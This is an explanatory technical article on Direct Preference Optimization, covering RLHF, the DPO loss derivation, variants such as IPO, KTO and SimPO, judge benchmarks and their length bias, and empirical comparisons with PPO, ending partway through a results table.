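# Direct Preference Optimization and its token-level variants

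## Preference data, language models and learning from human feedback

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments of which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. Each judgment covers a whole response, but a language model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time. The data do not record which tokens made a response better or worse, and the token-level variants of DPO are attempts to supply that information.

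### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks the most probable token or samples one from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next token.

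The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything before that position. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

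If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. The three logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, and they add up to −2.41, which is the logarithm of 0.09.

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each term is zero or negative, so length alone can lower the total. A response of 100 tokens at probability 0.9 each has a log-probability of about −10.5, while one of ten tokens at 0.5 each has about −6.9. Quantities built by adding or subtracting log-probabilities also split into per-token terms. One example is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the policy's probability for some text divided by another model's probability for the same text. Much of the work on token-level DPO starts from this per-token split.

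### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one marked chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). For example, the prompt might be "How many moons does Mars have?", with "Mars has two moons" as the chosen response and "Mars has three moons" as the rejected one. The label is a single bit indicating which response is better.

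Annotators compare responses instead of scoring them because comparing is easier. Xiao and Zhu point out that a scoring standard that all annotators can agree on and follow is hard to write, and that experts often give inconsistent marks to similar responses. Choosing between two responses can also be easier than writing a good one from scratch.

The labelers may be people, as they were for InstructGPT, an early and influential case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who ranked several responses to each prompt. Ranking a few responses produces many pairs, since four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The labels are noisy, though. In a later study at the AI company Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, according to the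 survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Anthropic had picked its crowdworkers for writing quality and accepted the lower agreement. Such labels also don't represent people in general. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned their model to a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, although labelers who had contributed no training data liked the result about as much.

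Another language model can also label the data using a human-written rubric. This is far cheaper, but the labels then reflect the labeling model's biases.

To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption that links choices to some underlying quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a number, the reward $r(x, y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference in rewards:

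$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the first is preferred with probability 0.73. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5.

Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give a preference probability of 0.73, because only the difference between them matters. Comparisons therefore leave the absolute level of the reward for a prompt undetermined, and the derivation of DPO depends on this. Assigning a single number to each response also means that the model cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) or distinguish a split between two camps of labelers from a small difference in quality.

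### The three steps of RLHF

The standard pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and training raises the log-probability of each token in those responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as a per-token update that teaches the model to reproduce particular text, whereas the later steps use whole responses and judgments of which is better. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy, and a frozen copy of it, the reference model, is the baseline for measuring later changes.

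In the second step, preference pairs train a reward model. This is usually another language model with a small change at the end: a linear layer takes the internal representation at the last token and turns it into one number, the score for the complete response. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. This is just the Bradley–Terry probability of the label, with a logarithm and a minus sign. A reward model that puts the chosen response ahead by 1 incurs a loss of 0.31; one that puts it behind by 1 incurs 1.31. Training on many pairs therefore pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. After training, the reward model can score any single response, including ones no person has ever read.

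The third step trains the policy to produce responses that score well, but holds it close to the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt it is the average log-ratio between policy and reference model, again over the policy's own responses:

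$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The divergence is zero if the policy has not moved, 0.19 if it has moved to 80% and 20%, and 0.64 if it has moved to 99% and 1%. The setting β determines how heavily divergence counts against reward, so a large β keeps the policy near the reference model.

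The KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and is reliable only for text similar to its training pairs. Wang and colleagues describe a direct test of this by Anthropic's researchers, who split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then optimized a policy against one model while tracking its score on the other. The scores agreed at first, but at high rewards the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other model did. The KL penalty limits how far a policy can drift into the region where the scores diverge. It also keeps responses varied, whereas maximizing reward alone could make the policy collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

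Ordinary gradient descent cannot handle this objective directly, because generating text involves discrete choices of tokens. The usual alternative is a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A value model predicts at each position how much reward is still to come. Comparing this prediction with what actually followed gives each token an advantage, which is positive if the outcome was better than expected. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the others, using clipping to limit the size of the change. If the limit is 20%, for instance, once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as probable as when the policy generated the response, raising its probability further does not improve PPO's objective.

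PPO takes a lot of memory and compute. It holds four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. It trains the policy and the value model at the same time. The policy must also generate new responses throughout training, which is slow because it produces tokens one at a time. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor this sampling, because it computes the policy's loss directly from each preference pair.

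Training also faces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each token contributed to the reward model's score. The reward model scores only the complete response, but training has to adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. In the moons of Mars example, it is clear which word explains the difference in score because only one word differs, but real responses run to hundreds of tokens and differ nearly everywhere.

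Ouyang and colleagues used this pipeline to train InstructGPT, and labelers preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF has since become one part of a longer training process. Lambert places preference training between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking a mathematical answer or running a program. He credits preference training mostly with improving style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

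### How researchers score the results

Qualities that are hard to specify are also hard to measure. Asking people to judge responses is slow and costly, so most comparisons of preference-training methods use a strong language model as the judge. Three benchmarks of this kind appear often in the literature.

MT-Bench, the oldest of these benchmarks, was introduced by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. A language model judges the answers, either by comparing two or by scoring one. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other.

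AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered them from 200,000 user queries on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. The judge compares each response with a baseline model's response twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the verdicts into a score.

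Many language-model judges are biased toward long answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model rated the padded version higher 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. But length can sway GPT-4 models too. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the same model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. That gap is larger than many published differences between training methods.

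Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero then estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the same model moved only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and across models the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell most in the corrected ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some of their apparent quality was due to length. The correction can fail if a model's responses don't include both long and short ones, which it needs to estimate the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

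Arena-Hard has a similar option, style control, which also adjusts for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for more detailed answers, its raw score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control on, it scored slightly lower with that instruction than without it, 39.8 against 41.7.

More recent judges vary. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other and the right verdict was a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter:

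| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Formatting mattered more for most of the judges. Four of the five strongly favored markdown over plain prose with the same content, and AlpacaEval's length correction doesn't correct for this. Judges that process images are also biased by length. The benchmark *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them more vulnerable to wordiness than to the order of the answers.

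Benchmarks with checkable answers need no judge. GSM-8K and MATH test mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, GPQA contains hard multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval gives instructions and uses a program to check whether the response follows them. Checking answers directly is much safer than relying on a judge for mathematics in particular. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, judging with its default prompt, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. But fixed questions can leak into training data, and a correct final answer is only part of what people want from a response. Zheng and colleagues also noted that scores on standard knowledge benchmarks barely differed between a chat model and the untuned model it was built on, even where users strongly preferred the chat model. They recommended combining such benchmarks with tests that use a judge.

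## How DPO turns a preference pair into a training loss

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF optimizes the policy to balance reward against divergence from the reference model. For any given reward function, the optimal policy can be written as an exact formula. DPO rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which turns the loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the policy.

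### From the RLHF objective to the loss

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the reward minus β times the log-ratio. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x, y)\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}\right]$$

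The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence between the policy and whatever stands in the denominator. But the denominators for all possible responses don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each of them by their total fixes this. The total is called the partition function:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Write $\pi^*$ for the distribution that results. The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

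$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the question about the moons of Mars has only two possible answers, "two moons" with a reward of 2 and "three moons" with a reward of 1, and the reference model gives each 50%. With β = 1, the factors are 7.39 and 2.72, and the rescaled probabilities are 73% and 27%. With β = 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, because a weaker penalty lets the same rewards move the policy further from the reference model.

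This formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the Mars example with β = 1, the two log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and $\log Z(x)$ is 1.62. Adding 1.62 to each log-ratio gives back the rewards of 2 and 1.

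The partition function is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

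For Mars, 0.38 minus −0.62 is 1, the same as the difference between the original rewards.

The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

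This is the loss used to train a reward model, except that the score is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, instead of the output of a separate network. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry.

### The gradient

Let $u$ be the margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model's terms disappear from the gradient because its parameters are frozen. For one pair this leaves

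$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-u)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$ sets the weight of the pair. Since $\sigma(-u)$ is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong label, the factor is close to $\beta$ when the pair is ranked wrongly by a wide margin, $\beta/2$ when both responses have the same implicit reward, and close to zero when the pair is ranked correctly by a wide margin.

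Without this factor, the update would be the same as in unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues tried that method on summarizing forum posts, and the trained model produced the word "when" dozens of times in a row. They attribute this to lowering likelihood without constraint. A log-probability has no lower bound, so an objective that rewards reducing it can keep improving long after the text has become incoherent. DPO's factor shrinks as the margin grows, which slows the reduction, although the factor never reaches zero.

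### A worked example

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its reference probability, and the rejected response about a twentieth of its own. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.474, and the gradient factor is 0.1 × σ(−0.5), or about 0.038. The table compares this with other points that the same pair might pass through:

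| State of the pair (β = 0.1) | Log-ratios, chosen and rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| Ranked correctly | +2 and −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| Ranked wrongly | −3 and +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.062 |
| Ranked correctly by far | +10 and −40 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

The loss responds slowly at this β. In the second row, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen by a factor of 148, but the implied probability that a labeler prefers the chosen response is only 62%, and the gradient factor is still three quarters of its initial size.

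Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a margin of 0.5, and the same loss and factor, even though both responses have become less probable. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a positive margin means the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the trained model than under the reference model. The chosen response may still be the less probable of the two.

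### Does the implicit reward lose any generality?

Not every reward function can be written as β times a log-ratio. In the Mars example with β = 1, rewards of 2 and 1 can't, because both answers would have to be more probable than under the reference model. Subtracting 1.62 from both rewards gives 0.38 and −0.62, which can be written this way and lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

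Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards give identical preference probabilities under Bradley–Terry and identical optimal policies under the RLHF objective. They prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains one that has DPO's form. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class produces it, because the formula above shows that the remainder is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy.

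Each class also contains only one such reward. If two of them differed by $f(x)$, one policy's probabilities would all be $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ times the other's. Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so $f(x)$ must be zero.

The proof assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Language models satisfy the second condition, at least in principle, because their final layer gives every token a nonzero probability.

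The theorem doesn't guarantee that any reward fits the data. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a preference (the logarithm of the chance of preferring one response divided by the chance of preferring the other) must add up across any three responses. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, each comparison has log-odds of about 1. The log-odds of A over C must then be about 2, which is a probability of 0.88. If people prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no assignment of rewards fits, even though the majority preferences still give the order A, B, C. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the preferences.

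RLHF has the same problem, because its reward model makes the same assumption. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when preferences violate Bradley–Terry, as long as some finite reward fits those preferences best.

The theorem also allows $\pi$ to be any distribution, but a network with limited parameters can represent only some distributions. Wills and colleagues cite separate work from 2026 showing that, because of this restriction, the policies available to DPO may be unable to express the reward behind the labels even when those labels follow Bradley–Terry.

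The data's coverage also matters. Suppose there are three possible responses and the dataset compares only the first two. A policy that gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has the same loss as one that gives them 20%, 10% and 70%, because both make the first response twice as likely as the second. Azar and colleagues make this point about their own loss, but it also applies to DPO's, because both losses depend only on ratios within pairs. The labels therefore don't determine the third response's probability, which depends on where training started and on how training on one text changes the probabilities of others.

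### What happens in a training step

As in RLHF, the policy and the frozen reference model both start as the fine-tuned model. If the preference data came from some other model and no fine-tuned version of that model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses, so that the reference model is at least close to the source of the text. Each step then goes as follows:

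1. Draw a batch of preference pairs (64 in Rafailov and colleagues' default settings).
2. Run the policy on each prompt with its chosen response, and again with its rejected response. The text already exists, so a single pass gives the probability of every token in it. Add up the logarithms over the response to get its log-probability.
3. Get the same two log-probabilities from the reference model.
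4. Compute the log-ratios, the margin and the loss for each pair, and average the loss over the batch.
5. Compute the gradient and update the policy's parameters.

The policy and the reference model start out identical, so every pair begins with a loss of 0.693. Training changes only the policy, so the reference model's log-probabilities stay the same. A program can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and remove the reference model from memory. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half.

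β controls how far the policy has to move before the loss flattens out. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 requires a difference of 5 between the two log-ratios. At β = 0.5, a difference of 1 is enough, so the push on the pair weakens sooner and the policy stays nearer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarization.

None of these steps measures the KL divergence. The KL penalty enters the loss only through the log-ratios, and Lambert points out that the dataset and β together determine how far the policy ends up from the reference model. A reinforcement learning run can measure the divergence on fresh samples during training, and some runs adjust the penalty based on that measurement.

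### IPO, KTO and SimPO

DPO now has many variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the part of the loss they change. Three of the best known still treat each response as a whole.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Most datasets label each pair only once, so the observed preference is always 100%, even if four labelers in five would have agreed. Bradley–Terry can match 100% only with an infinite difference in rewards. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and no value of β makes it stop. IPO sets a finite target for the difference between the log-ratios:

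$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Here τ plays the role of β. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which is the difference in the worked example, so IPO would leave that difference unchanged while DPO would keep increasing it. If there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives each 50%, and labelers always prefer the first, then DPO's optimum gives the first response 100% at any β, while IPO's gives it 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1.

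Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible actions. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) identifies a drawback of the fixed target. If the reference model's log-probability is higher by 8 for the rejected response than for the preferred one, reaching a target of 5 still leaves it higher by 3. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, constrains only the ratio between the two responses. Each probability can therefore still drift from its reference value.

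Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) changes the data as well as the loss. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses marked desirable or undesirable, which are easier to collect than pairs. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Writing $\ell$ for a response's log-ratio and $z_0$ for the reference point, the loss is

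$$\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\big] \text{ if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell))\big] \text{ if undesirable}$$

DPO compares the chosen response's log-ratio with the rejected response's. KTO doesn't use pairs, so it compares each response's log-ratio with $z_0$, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. To compute $z_0$, KTO matches the prompts in a batch with responses to other prompts, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable responses from one dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the rest did better than one trained with DPO on the full dataset. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be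 more factual, builds on KTO and mentions this tolerance of imbalance.

KTO also weights difficult examples differently from DPO. DPO's gradient factor is largest for the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, while KTO's gradient shrinks for log-ratios far from $z_0$ in either direction. This protects KTO from mislabeled data, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it may also ignore hard examples that are correctly labeled.

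Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, observed that a model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference model involved, so DPO trains one quantity and generation depends on another. Among the training pairs that their DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, almost half had a chosen response with a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. SimPO uses β times that average as the reward and requires the chosen response to win by a set amount γ. Writing $a_\theta(y)$ for the average, the loss is

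$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Averaging matters because the total log-probability tends to be lower for longer responses. In the earlier comparison of 100 tokens at probability 0.9 with ten at 0.5, the longer response has the lower total but a much higher average per token, −0.11 against −0.69. RRHF, a method from about the same time as DPO, already averaged this way, though Liu and colleagues note that it still needed a reward model to rank the responses.

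When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero gave 16.8%. SimPO ran about 20% faster than ordinary DPO and used about 10% less memory, although DPO could match the memory saving by storing the reference log-probabilities in advance. But nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy close to the initial model. Meng and colleagues saw little drift with small learning rates and varied data, but they accept that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. Other methods build on SimPO, including *MDPO* (2025), which applies preference training to mathematical reasoning.

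Meng and colleagues also compared all four losses, tuning each one separately. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning on public data, while "Instruct" models were the developers' own tuned releases, trained further on pairs of their own responses:

| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
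| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO's lead is consistent, but its inventors ran the comparison. KTO's inventors, Ethayarajh and colleagues, got a different result for their own method. On the mathematics benchmark GSM-8K, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO scored 40.0% with the same starting model and dataset, and KTO generally matched or beat DPO in their other tests. The ranking evidently depends on the models, the settings and the benchmark. Lambert thinks the choice of loss matters far less than the base model and the data. The table supports this view, since moving from Llama 3 Base to Llama 3 Instruct adds 22 points to DPO's score, while the largest difference between any two losses in the same column is 12 points.

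## How DPO compares with training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy in theory, but their results can differ because training data is limited and optimization is imperfect. DPO performed better in the first experiments, but in most later comparisons, RLHF with PPO or versions of DPO that keep sampling new responses did better.

### The original experiments

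Rafailov and colleagues began with a task where they could compute the true reward. They gave GPT-2-large the opening of a film review, which it had to continue in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores. They did 22 training runs across several methods, mostly varying how far each method could move from the reference model, and measured average reward and KL divergence from that model every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

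In the second task, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, where the choice is more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell less.

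Human judges also compared the two methods directly and preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points based on 272 responses. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries in the same comparison 54% of the time when also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47% of the time when not asked.

Rafailov and colleagues then ran the same two models on news articles, with no further training. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time.

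The last task, dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO-trained model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model they had started from. As a rough substitute, they sampled 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better. None of the models in these experiments had more than 6 billion parameters.

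### Later comparisons with PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion. When Llama 2 7B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 rated PPO's responses better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, with the rest tied.

The difference was much larger on competitive programming. On the CodeContest benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model could submit ten programs per problem, chosen from 1,000 attempts. It solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO, it wrote meaningless code and solved none. But PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. The result therefore favors reinforcement learning with a reliable checker, but it doesn't show how PPO would have done with a learned reward model.

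Xu and colleagues also found that PPO is easy to run badly. On introductory problems from another programming benchmark, APPS, their basic version of PPO cut the same model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised the rate to 44.4%.

Poor tuning might also explain PPO's weak results on film reviews, although Rafailov and colleagues made some effort to tune it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the results to the reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs. The reward model can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also did worse than DPO when it had the true reward.

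The most even-handed comparison is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five preference datasets. It trained PPO's reward model on exactly the pairs that DPO used. PPO scored higher than DPO with all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

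The choice of data mattered more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, which consists of model-written responses rated separately for qualities such as helpfulness. PPO trained on it reached 62.2. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised that only to 62.8, mostly through gains in mathematics, even though the larger model was much better at picking the best of 16 responses.

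### Fixed data and fresh samples

One explanation for PPO's advantage is that it trains on the policy's own responses, while DPO trains on a fixed set that may be quite different. DPO's loss does not constrain the probabilities of responses missing from the dataset. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also assigned overly high rewards to some missing responses, but the KL penalty, which PPO computes on the policy's own samples, kept their probabilities low.

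They saw a similar problem on a safety dataset. Their starting model had learned from general instructions, and its responses differed from those in the preference pairs. The table gives the share of safe responses after training, and helpfulness relative to a public model called Beaver:

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
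| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

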